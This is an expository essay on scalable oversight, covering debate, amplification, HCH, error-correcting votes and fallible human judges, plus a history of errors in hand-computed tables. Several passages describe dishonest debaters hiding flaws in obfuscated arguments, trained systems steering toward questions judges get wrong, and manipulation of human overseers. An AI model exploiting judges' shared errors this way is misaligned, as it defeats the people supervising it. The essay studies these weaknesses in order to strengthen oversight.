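# How reliable humans are as the ground truth for scalable oversight

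## Scalable oversight and the human judgement it relies on

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. It is needed because developers train these systems by having people rate their answers, programs or actions, then pushing the systems towards whatever people rate highly. This works as long as the ratings track quality. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simple case where they stop doing so. A model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. The model will still learn from any ratings they give.

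Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or say whether a car is driving well. Neither can provide an adequate signal for designing a city's transit system. Waiting to see how the design turns out would take ten years for each data point, while a quick substitute such as user satisfaction would reward the model for raising satisfaction by any means, including manipulation.

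### A proof too long to read

Mathematics now has an extreme example of work that no reviewer can check in full. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had produced it with Claude, the company's model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each inference. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts its length in ordinary prose at about 60,000 pages. A referee who read ten pages every day would need more than sixteen years to finish it.

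Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, replayed all 175,187 modules through Lean's kernel, the small program that checks individual inferences, without one rejection. Two independently written kernels also accepted the full proof. People therefore didn't have to check the inferences themselves, and what remained for them was small enough to read. They had to judge whether the formal statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof checker can confirm only that the code proves the statement it is given. This judgement comes first among the four criteria in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and it relies on careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory.

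Most checking work does not shrink like that. Ordinary software rarely comes with a formal statement of what it should do, so a proof kernel usually can't verify it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company, and found that AI-assisted authoring had increased the burden on reviewers. They received more and larger changes, and authors took less responsibility for them. Reviewers who used AI to help did not report less difficulty keeping up. Reviewers' role was moving towards design and intent, roughly like that of the human experts in the Lean case, but with much weaker guarantees about the underlying code.

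### Debate and amplification

Debate is meant to help a human judge a large piece of work by having two AI systems argue about it. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), both systems see a question and commit to an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument instead of surveying every consideration, on the assumption that a strong opponent would have raised a better objection if there were one.

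Irving and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a proof thousands of pages long. One debater names the first faulty lemma, the other defends it, and the dispute narrows until it reaches one inference simple enough for a person who doesn't know the field to judge. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether people are good at checking logical steps full of words they don't understand. The scheme depends on what they call an empirical claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also have a theorem that supports the scheme. If a fast algorithm replaces the human judge, perfectly played debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who only checks a proposed answer can settle only questions in NP, a class that is probably much smaller.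 But the theorem assumes that the judge applies the rule correctly every time.

In amplification, a person works with an AI model as an assistant, and there is no opponent. When a question is too hard, the person picks a subquestion that would help, and the model answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person answers the original question, and the model is trained to give that answer directly. The improved model is the assistant in the next round. At first the model's answers are random, so the person is effectively alone, but each round lets them answer slightly harder questions together. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

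Amplification relies on human decisions both to choose the subquestions and to combine the answers. Combining the answers can require value judgements. Someone comparing two transit designs, for example, has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth and which risks are tolerable, with no external measure to correct them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that where there is no external ground truth, the decomposition defines the task. Their experiments trained models on five small algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decisions from that program, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The small number of decisions is encouraging, but the experiments did not test whether humans can usefully split up real problems,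 as the paper points out.

Both proposals save human time by training another model to predict what the person would have decided, then using its predictions for most of the decisions. If people make a mistake consistently, the model learns it and repeats it in the decisions it makes for them.

### HCH, the ideal behind the schemes

In the limiting case of amplification, delegation continues without limit and every assistant is a perfect copy of the person. Paul Christiano described this case in a 2016 Arbital post, *Humans consulting HCH*, and gave it the recursive name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano offered HCH as the best precisely specified model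 of "a human's enlightened judgment", but called it "pretty problematic" and said there were few contenders to replace it.

Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with human players, gave a small example in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. It starts from the holiday question again. Written out, with the passport questions one level further down, the tree looks like this:

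- Where should I go on holiday?
  - Which climates do I like?
  - What do flights to each place cost?
  - Can I travel there in time?
    - Which places require a passport?
    - Is my passport ready?

Each line goes to a separate copy, who reports to the copy one level up. A debate about the same holiday would follow only the passport branch. Real trees would be far bigger. If every copy asked ten subquestions, a tree ten levels deep would need ten billion copies at the bottom level alone, so HCH can only be a target for trained models to approximate.

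An earlier essay by Christiano, *Implementing our considered judgment*, puts the idea mathematically. Let J be any source of answers, and let R[J] be the answers a person would give after working on each question for a few days with J at hand. R[J] ought to improve on J, since the person can consult J as often as they like. J counts as the person's considered judgement when J = R[J], so that further reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if the answers can be random, but not that there is only one. The essay's chess example shows how others could arise. Someone works out who wins from a position by asking who wins from the positions that can follow it, but forgets that a game can loop. The questions then form a circle, and almost any answer will be consistent with itself.

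Scalable oversight also depends on whether the person is capable enough. A four-year-old with unlimited access to a four-year-old's considered judgement would still have nothing sensible to say about political economy, and adults may stand in the same relation to some harder subject. Christiano, who raises this objection himself, thinks there is a good chance that adults are past some threshold, because they know to ask how to approach a question before they try to answer it. That seems right for chess, since an adult could eventually play perfectly by working through the game tree, but it is only a hope for political economy.

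### Four things the ideal can mean

"What careful humans would conclude" sounds like one standard. It covers at least four, and they can give different answers.

The most familiar approach is one person thinking for longer. The time allowed is a few days in the essay on considered judgement and ten thousand years in later discussions of HCH. The attraction is that a single mind holds the whole question throughout. But the person may tire, drift or change their values along the way, so somebody has to decide at what point to accept their conclusion.

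Many short-lived copies of a person differ from one person with enough time to do the whole task. Someone choosing a house might have hundreds of cities to consider. Given enough time, they could visit every neighbourhood in turn. Copies of them could do it all at once, each spending a day on one feature of one neighbourhood. But no copy would gain the experience that the lone traveller would have by the hundredth city, and the copies would all have the same blind spots because they are the same person.

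A team of experts brings in knowledge that the original person lacks. Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification should work because organisations often do better than individuals. They add that copies of a model would be easier to coordinate because they would have no office politics or conflicting preferences. But copies would lack the differences in training that may help experts catch each other's mistakes. Experts may also disagree, and then the conclusion depends on who was on the team and how it settled the disagreement.

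The last approach is a tree of small judgements, made by people who could be strangers and who don't need to consider the whole question. Barnes noted that acting out a tree of 30 questions takes 30 different people, because each should see only their own part. The weak point is combining the answers. If the question did not divide cleanly, every small answer could be right and the overall answer still wrong.

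HCH is a tree of copies of one person, so the copies share that person's blind spots, and errors can also arise where they pass work to each other. If people keep their opinions after another week's thought, that is some evidence for trusting one person who thinks for longer, but almost none for trusting a tree.

### Kinds of error

Repeating a judgement removes some human errors but not others. A random error varies from one attempt or person to the next, as when a clerk misreads a digit that the next clerk reads correctly. If three judges each go wrong one time in ten, independently, a majority of them goes wrong only about 2.8% of the time. A systematic error recurs whenever the same question is asked in the same way. Similarly, different people can make correlated errors, which are mistakes they make together more often than chance would produce. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority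 vote of several judges as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. The vote will help only if the judges hold different beliefs.

An experiment in the debate paper illustrates the difference, though its judge was a neural network and not a person. The network had to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were fairly scattered. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. The lies that still succeeded mostly claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The authors attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so they could not show a gap where an 8 would have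 a stroke. Debate considerably reduced the total error, but most of the remaining error came from a weakness that an adversary could exploit every time.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often different people give an item the same label, and test-retest consistency measures how often one person repeats an earlier answer. Both can be high even when the answers are wrong, for example when two annotators make the same mistake. Measuring accuracy requires an independent source for the right answer, which nobody has on the tasks that call for scalable oversight. AISI deals with this by assuming that a model's output has some true quality that people could know in theory, even if they cannot see it yet. If the right answer is instead defined as what people would conclude under ideal conditions, a systematic error that survives all the extra time and help no longer counts as an error.

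### Two questions about the ideal

To serve as ground truth, idealised human judgement must first be well-defined, meaning that its description picks out exactly one answer. The four readings and the looping chess game are both reasons to doubt that it is. Philosophers also disagreed about similar ideals long before anyone considered training models on them.

Scalable oversight also depends on whether the judgement is stable, meaning that small changes in who is asked, how, in what order or for how long do not alter it. An ideal could pass the first test and fail this one. In the holiday tree, the answer changes from Bali to Alaska if one copy misreads an expiry date. Irving and colleagues describe a related warning sign that experimenters can measure: if each new statement still swings the judge at the end of a debate, the method is not working. According to AISI, oversight methods depend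 on the principle that "small changes in inputs shouldn't produce drastically different outputs", and it may not be possible to prove that they satisfy it. AISI calls for experiments that test the effect of small changes with human participants, and its agenda lists them among the questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

Theorists have modelled the person as a human oracle, a source of answers that may be random or wrong, to find out how much error a procedure can tolerate. Christiano's essay reduces the practical question to whether a step meant to correct errors removes them at a higher rate than it adds them. His intuition is that it does when people are careful. In human computing offices, clerks worked out mathematical tables by hand, and in crowdsourced labelling, strangers each label a few items online. Both are relevant to his intuition because they built large results from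 small human judgements, and both measured the errors, including some that got past the checks.

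## What theory says about human errors and when they can be corrected

### Majority votes

If three independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. The majority is wrong when two or three judges err. If each errs with probability p, exactly two err with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three err with probability p³. At p = 0.1, the sum is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028. With five such judges, the error rate falls to about 0.9%, and it approaches zero as more vote.

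Suppose that on 2% of questions everyone makes the same mistake, perhaps because a phrase misleads them all. This can happen even in arithmetic, where people working separately have agreed on a wrong number. Each person still errs 10% of the time overall, so their error rate on the other 98% is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 8.2%. A majority of three errs on about 1.9% of those questions, so its overall error rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.019 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%. With five voters the rate falls to about 2.5%, but adding more voters can't bring it below 2%.

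Testing each voter separately would not distinguish these cases, because the individual error rate is 10% in both. Looking for questions on which the voters disagree would not help much either, because they agree on the questions that they all get wrong.

Voting can also make errors more likely. If a yes-or-no question is so misleading that each person gets it wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people is wrong 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of a large crowd is almost always wrong.

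### Trees of a thousand judgements

Amplification and HCH build one answer out of many small judgements, so errors can arise at many points. If a tree has 1,000 leaf judgements that must all be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Taking the majority of three people's judgements on every leaf cuts the error per leaf from 1% to about 0.03%, and the tree succeeds about 74% of the time. With five people per leaf, or 5,000 judgements in total, the error per leaf falls to about 0.001% and the tree succeeds 99% of the time. Majority voting can therefore make a fragile computation dependable, provided that the errors are independent.

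A small rate of shared error removes most of this gain. If the individual error rate stays at 1% but everyone errs together on 0.1% of questions, a tree with 1,000 leaves will contain one such question on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| People voting on each leaf | Tree succeeds if all errors are independent | Tree succeeds if everyone errs together on 0.1% of questions |
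|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 36.5% |
| Any number | approaches 100% | never above 36.8% |

An auditor would need about 1,000 questions with known answers to expect to see even one of these shared errors.

The calculation applies to trees that combine their answers with AND, so that one wrong leaf ruins the result. Mathematical proofs have this form, but many empirical arguments do not. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that stands if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If 667 out of 1,000 papers do, it would take 167 wrong judgements to overturn the majority. A 1% error rate produces about ten, and the shared error adds only about one more question on which voting fails, so this tree hardly needs voting.

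The margin matters more than the rule for combining answers, though. If 500 papers out of 999 support a claim, one wrong judgement can reverse the majority, and with a 1% error rate on each paper the majority comes out wrong about 44% of the time. A tree that combines its answers with OR accepts a claim if any one of several reasons holds. It can miss some good reasons and still be right, as long as it finds one, but a single bad reason can make it accept a false claim. The tree's designer can sometimes widen the margin by approaching a question from several directions, but a proof can't be turned into a majority vote among its lemmas, because it needs all of them to be true.

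### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, which builds a form of voting into amplification. He needed it because combining many decisions makes an assistant more capable but less reliable. If an answer draws on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, the answer has nearly a 10% chance of being badly wrong.

In his model the assistant is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and adversarial with probability ε. The procedure draws three assistants at random, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. Each assistant then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Two adversaries would win, but the procedure draws two only about 3ε² of the time. It draws a single adversary about 3ε of the time. If the two honest assistants could not tell the adversary's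 proposal from each other's, the procedure would pick it one time in three, and the failure rate would be back at ε. The procedure therefore lowers the failure rate only if honest assistants recognise good proposals at better than chance.

If honest assistants always recognise each other's good proposals, the two steps together reduce the error rate, provided it starts low enough. From a starting rate of 0.1%, combining ten decisions raises it to about 1%, and the vote then lowers it to about 0.03%. But from 1%, the same two steps give 10% and then 2.8%, which is worse than the starting rate. The break-even point in this example is about one error in 300. Christiano expected honest assistants to be imperfect at recognising each other's good proposals, so voting might only divide the error rate by some constant. He thought it plausible, but not certain, that the gains would still outweigh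 the losses.

Correcting human errors is harder than ordinary fault-tolerant computing for several reasons. Working computers given the same sum will agree, but three people asked for a plan will probably produce three different plans. In Christiano's extreme case, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, each assistant picks at random, and none can recognise a good answer except its own. The error rate stays at 1% however many assistants take part. When a plan has many steps, the vote on the first step may also commit the group to an idea that only one member understands. And an adversary much cleverer than the others could sway the discussion as well as the vote.

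In the model, failure is also equally likely on every question. Questions on which the assistant nearly always fails are a separate problem, which Christiano called security amplification. Voting makes this problem worse, for the reason given above.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Voting repeats every judgement in the tree, while debate is designed to avoid most of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this is possible for any computation of reasonable length that consults people along the way. In the simplest version, one AI writes out every step of the computation, another points to a step that it says is wrong, and a person checks only that step, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of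 computing power, and the judge needs far less.

A longer version allows for human inconsistency. It treats the person as an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability for each question and an independent draw each time. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, which must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice states the probability that a person would call a given study flawed, for instance 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the fraction who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

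This handles disagreement between raters well. But Alice is predicting what raters will say, so the study itself affects her best answer only through their judgments. If a common misunderstanding leads three in four raters to see a flaw that isn't there, her best answer is 3/4.

The theorem also requires that the computation not be too sensitive to these probabilities. A computation is K-Lipschitz if shifting the oracle's answer probabilities by at most some small amount, on every question at once, shifts the probability of the final verdict by less than K times that amount. With K = 2, a one-percentage-point shift in how often people say yes changes the verdict's probability by less than two points. For the thousand-leaf AND tree, K would be around 1,000. The number of human answers grows with K², so the protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.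 Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of human answers grows, but not for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

Two other assumptions are that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately and that a complete argument exists that people could have checked step by step, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of an oracle that is wrong on some questions as an open problem. They suggest studying errors on a limited set of questions that an adversary chooses, or on a random set.

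### Prover-estimator debate and stable arguments

Writing out every step is a heavy requirement, and the original debate proposal avoided it by letting the debaters expand only the part in dispute. That version is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a claim into subclaims so that neither side can find the faulty one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each but doesn't have to locate the error. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is off and says whether it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the debate reaches a question for a human. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about Bob's mistake. If she has hidden a flaw so well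 that she can't find it herself, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and she can't tell which of his probabilities are wrong.

Bob can doubt every claim a little, which creates a problem for honest provers. In an AND of 1,000 true subclaims, he can lower his probability for each by a tenth of a percentage point and conclude that the whole is almost certainly false, though every estimate looks fine. The protocol therefore needs arguments that are ρ-stable, meaning that if each subanswer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

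The number ρ is the smallest total weight the subclaims can have if every group of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must weigh at least 1. In the example of 667 supporting papers out of 1,000, it takes 167 reversals to change the conclusion, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1/167 and ρ is about 4. For 500 supporting papers out of 999, one reversal is enough, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 500. For the AND tree, ρ is 1,000.

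An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so its main theorem failed. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by limiting each subclaim's overall probability of error instead of using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, not to be safe. An honest Bob can still win on average against a false claim when the argument for it is unstable. But if Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol will reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this, arguing that we should be suspicious of any argument that needs many imprecise judgements to all be exactly right. They suggest that debaters could send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and keep debate for messier evidence. That would suit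 the Riemann proof, whose millions of lines form an AND tree. Every line must be correct, and human judges could never be precise enough to check them all.

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive, meaning that ρ exceeds an agreed limit. If it is, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the weights above. If her conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong must weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, with three levels and ρ = 4. The full tree has 970,299 leaves, but Bob catches a false claim with probability at least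 1/64 in each debate, so 300 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would expose it about 99% of the time.

The new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the older one held only on average. The paper also proves that the number of human judgements must grow as ρᵈ for any protocol that can only ask people questions and receive their answers, so better debate rules alone can't remove this requirement when an argument is unstable. Li and colleagues think that going further would require access to human judgement by some means other than asking questions. They doubt that the classical method, which needs something like the source code of that judgement, could be adapted.

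In both protocols, the human's answer at a leaf is correct by definition. Stability limits how much small errors in the debaters' claims grow as they move up the tree, and would do the same for a small chance of human error at each leaf. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an error probability of 0.1% at the leaves becomes at most 6.4% at the top. If people reliably get a question wrong, the error probability is 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the error at the top.

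### A debate that allows for systematic error

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers people who get some questions wrong every time. He writes the human oracle as H: X → ΔY, which maps each question in X to a probability distribution over the possible answers Y, because people don't always give the same reply.

Let M be the full computation that the debate is meant to shortcut, such as a tree that consults people at its leaves, and let M(H) be its result when the human H answers. The usual theory assumes that M(H) is safe. For this to hold when H is noisy, M must repeat its questions often enough to average out the noise. If H is systematically wrong about something, M must reach its conclusion through other questions. In a forum comment, Irving separates this assumption from the question of whether training produces debaters who report what M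 would have concluded, and warns that human bias can break the assumption even before training is considered.

Irving then describes a more realistic starting point, a computation N that would be safe with perfect people, or perhaps with people who make only random errors, but isn't safe with real ones. The aim is to state a weaker assumption about people and strengthen the debate until that assumption is enough. His candidate assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, but nobody knows which ones.

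As before, Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it, but Bob may now choose a classifier, R, that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. If the human is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. This lets him simulate the worst pattern of human error that the assumption allows. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that survives every such pattern. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters, who could only use patterns that are easy to describe.

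Suppose μ gives equal weight to each of a tree's 1,000 leaves. Bob can overwrite one leaf at ε = 0.1%, which is enough to defeat an AND. He would need to overwrite 167 leaves to defeat 667 supporting papers, so Alice is safe until ε reaches nearly 17%.

A complete list of marked questions would be far too long for Bob to write out. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up, resetting him every time so that he can't adapt. The judge samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many. This keeps the rule consistent, but Cliff must work out his whole strategy in advance. Irving would like to build Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't yet know how, because the same question may come up in different branches of the tree.

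### Which questions the error rate covers

A more basic difficulty is choosing μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally get, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters end up asking. Irving points out that these may be very different. Suppose human judges are wrong about 1% of a million ordinary questions. That is 10,000 questions, so debaters could fill all 1,000 leaves of a debate with questions the judges get wrong.

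Training could push debaters in that direction without anyone intending it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train systems for human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Framing may add to the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it, even in a debate that reaches the correct verdict. That paper concerns the whole interaction, but the point also matters for the oracle model, in which an answer depends only on the question.

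Developers can run trained debaters and observe which questions come up, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

Wei Dai, who has written on philosophy and AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone would set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare with the human ones, so Dai could not see how an experiment would measure the error rate.

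Irving gave two replies. In some cases, more resources produce more accurate answers, for instance when a team has more expertise and more time. Comparing ordinary judgements with the team's would then give some information about ε, if μ is known, which he admits is hard. This seems right, but the comparison measures only the errors that the team doesn't share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the team makes the same mistake on 2% of all questions, the comparison shows an error rate of 3%. Statistical methods such as the Dawid-Skene model, which estimate error rates from disagreements between people, also miss errors that people share.

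Irving's other reply was that developers could raise ε until the debate stopped making progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. He said that this option "isn't amazing" but expected to need it for many safety settings. It gives as much protection as the task allows, which may not be enough. If people are wrong on 5% of the relevant questions and the work stalls above 2%, developers will settle just below 2%, and they won't learn from the procedure that this is too low.

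Dai also asked what kinds of questions have arguments robust enough to survive Bob's rule, and offered a pessimistic analogy. In it, an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually halt replaces the human, μ is uniform over programs, and the debate is about whether one particular program halts. The queries that bear on that program are a tiny share of all possible queries, so Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers to all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. Irving did not address the analogy in his replies. Dai also wondered whether Bob really gets to choose his classifier after seeing the question. It seems that he does, because Irving's protocol with Cliff starts from the question and takes the copy of Bob afterwards.

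The same problem seems to apply to questions that people answer. Any one topic, such as whether a particular AI system is safe to release, is a tiny fraction of the questions people are asked. If ε is measured over a natural distribution of questions, even a small ε might let Bob overwrite every human answer on that topic. Measuring ε over the debaters' own questions prevents this, but then people have to be reliable on the strange questions that debaters choose.

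Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate ε is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth, and these mistakes may be fairly random, while manipulation produces errors in a chosen direction. If debaters can influence how often people make mistakes, they partly control ε.

Irving's fairly modest hope for the scheme is that a debate will report uncertainty when a plausible set of human errors could reverse its answer. In a related exchange with Dai about philosophical questions, he compared this to physics, where people noticed the limits of Newton's theory long before they had a replacement. Dai doubted that anyone could say formally where our philosophical theories hold, and thought people are easily led into bad arguments and hard to talk out of them. If Dai is right, the debaters may not be able to tell the judge when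 to stop trusting people.

### Later results on fallible judges

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) makes some progress on the case where a limited number of answers are wrong. In its setting, a single AI tries to convince a judge, with no opponent. A computation is called ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For such computations, the judge can combine cryptographic checks with spot checks of the answers, and the number of spot checks grows roughly as 1/ε. For example, if more than 5% of the answers the AI reports are false, 60 random checks will find at least one false answer about 95% of the time.

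Here the fraction refers to the questions posed during the computation, so there is no separate natural distribution to consider. Chen and colleagues argue that people should want robustness anyway, since a result that a few human slips could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Rephrasing might remove a misleading phrase, but neither method would correct a false belief that everyone holds. Like the leaves of a debate, the spot checks can't catch a mistake that people share, because they only compare the AI's report with the human's answer.

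Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow the person to be wrong. They observe that the earlier analyses treat human judgements "as defining what is correct". Their paper instead has the person check a claim whose truth is already fixed. For example, a conference organiser might check a schedule for conflicts by picking one of its requirements at random. If there are J requirements and at least one conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it. The paper bounds the chance of accepting any false claim, whatever the AI says, given limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

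More checking is not always better in this model. Suppose a false claim has at most a 50% chance of surviving each check, and a true one has a 98% chance. Ten checks let through fewer than one false claim in 1,000, but they also reject about 18% of true ones. A tired reviewer would do worse on both counts. Splitting the work into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the added chances for error.

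Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations with language models on both sides, so they did not measure how often real people get such checks wrong. The model also excludes statements without a definite truth value. This doesn't matter for a schedule or a matrix product, but it means the model doesn't cover a choice between two transit designs unless somebody first settles what would make one of them the right answer.

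## How many errors hand-computed tables contained

A logarithm has only one correct value, so arithmetic is a good way to measure how often careful people make mistakes. Until electronic machines replaced them in the middle of the twentieth century, people called computers calculated such values by hand, usually following a worksheet that a mathematician had prepared. Printers set the results in books of tables, and anyone who needed a logarithm or a sine looked it up.

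Most of the work of computing a table by hand was addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences rise by 2 each time. A human computer who knows only this can continue the table indefinitely, adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then 9 to 16 to get 25. The differences between logarithms don't follow such an exact rule, but they come close enough for the method to work over a short stretch, after which a mathematician can supply new starting values. But each entry depends on the one before, so one slip can spoil several in a row.

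Sailors relied on tables to find their longitude. A navigator measured the angle between the moon and a star, looked up the Greenwich time at which the tables predicted that angle, and compared it with local time. Each hour of difference meant 15 degrees of longitude. The moon takes nearly two minutes to move one minute of arc against the stars, so an error of one minute of arc in the predicted angle shifted a ship's calculated position by about 27 nautical miles at the equator. In *The Calculating Engine*, Dionysius Lardner (1834) estimated that predicting the position of a single star required at least ten other tables, and that Jupiter and Saturn required 116 each. Surveyors, engineers and insurers had their own tables.

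### Three computing organisations

Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, founded the *Nautical Almanac*, an annual volume of predictions for navigators whose first edition covered 1767. The people who computed it worked at home around the country, and Maskelyne sent them instructions by post. They started from existing tables of the motions of the sun and moon, so their results could be no more accurate than those tables. Astronomers replaced the lunar tables after ten years, and several more times by 1834.

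France's revolutionary government wanted trigonometric tables for its new decimal division of the right angle. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge, took the idea of dividing the labour from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, describes three groups. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group worked out starting values and prepared the sheets, and a third group only added and subtracted. Lardner put the third group at nearly 100 people, while Prony wrote of 60 or 80 in one account and 150 to 200 in another. Roegel, who consulted the salary lists, thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. He estimates that the project needed about 400,000 values, each computed twice. At 100 correct values per person per day, 16 people could have finished in 500 days.

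According to Lardner, the computers who made the fewest errors understood nothing beyond addition. The claim is encouraging for any scheme that gives small pieces of a problem to people who can't see the whole, but he gives no figures to support it. Prony's staff finished in 1796, but the full tables were never printed, so ordinary users had no chance to find the mistakes.

The largest of the three organisations was the Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), a New Deal agency, set it up to give work to unemployed people. Its staff reached about 450, according to *Prehistory*, a short history by NIST, the US standards institute. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician, led the committee that planned the calculations. Most computers only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all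 the division. The computers didn't understand negative numbers, so the project had them write in black and red pencil. A sign on the wall gave the rules: black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and anyone with one of each should hand the sheet to Group 2. Roegel (2017) notes in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* that keeping people busy with useful work mattered more than finishing quickly.

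### Lardner's counts

Lardner's article contains the best-known counts of errors in printed tables. He picked forty volumes at random from the catalogue of a private library with 140 volumes of tables, and counted the errors listed in their errata. There were more than 3,700, or over 90 per volume. He doesn't say how many entries the forty volumes held, so we can't calculate the error rate per entry. He does say that the printed figures in the whole library covered more than 16,000 square feet. If the forty volumes were typical, they had about four acknowledged errors for every five square feet.

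Several of Lardner's other counts concern navigation tables. One person found more than 1,000 errors in the first edition of the *Requisite Tables*, a set of about thirty tables that sailors used with the almanac. The Board of Longitude, which published them, also issued tables for correcting observed lunar distances. The errata for the lunar distance tables listed more than 1,100 errors over seven folio pages, and that list had mistakes that required further errata. The astronomer Francis Baily found more than 500 errors in the solar and lunar tables behind the almanac. Lardner doesn't say how many entries any of these tables had, so we can't calculate their error rates from his counts.

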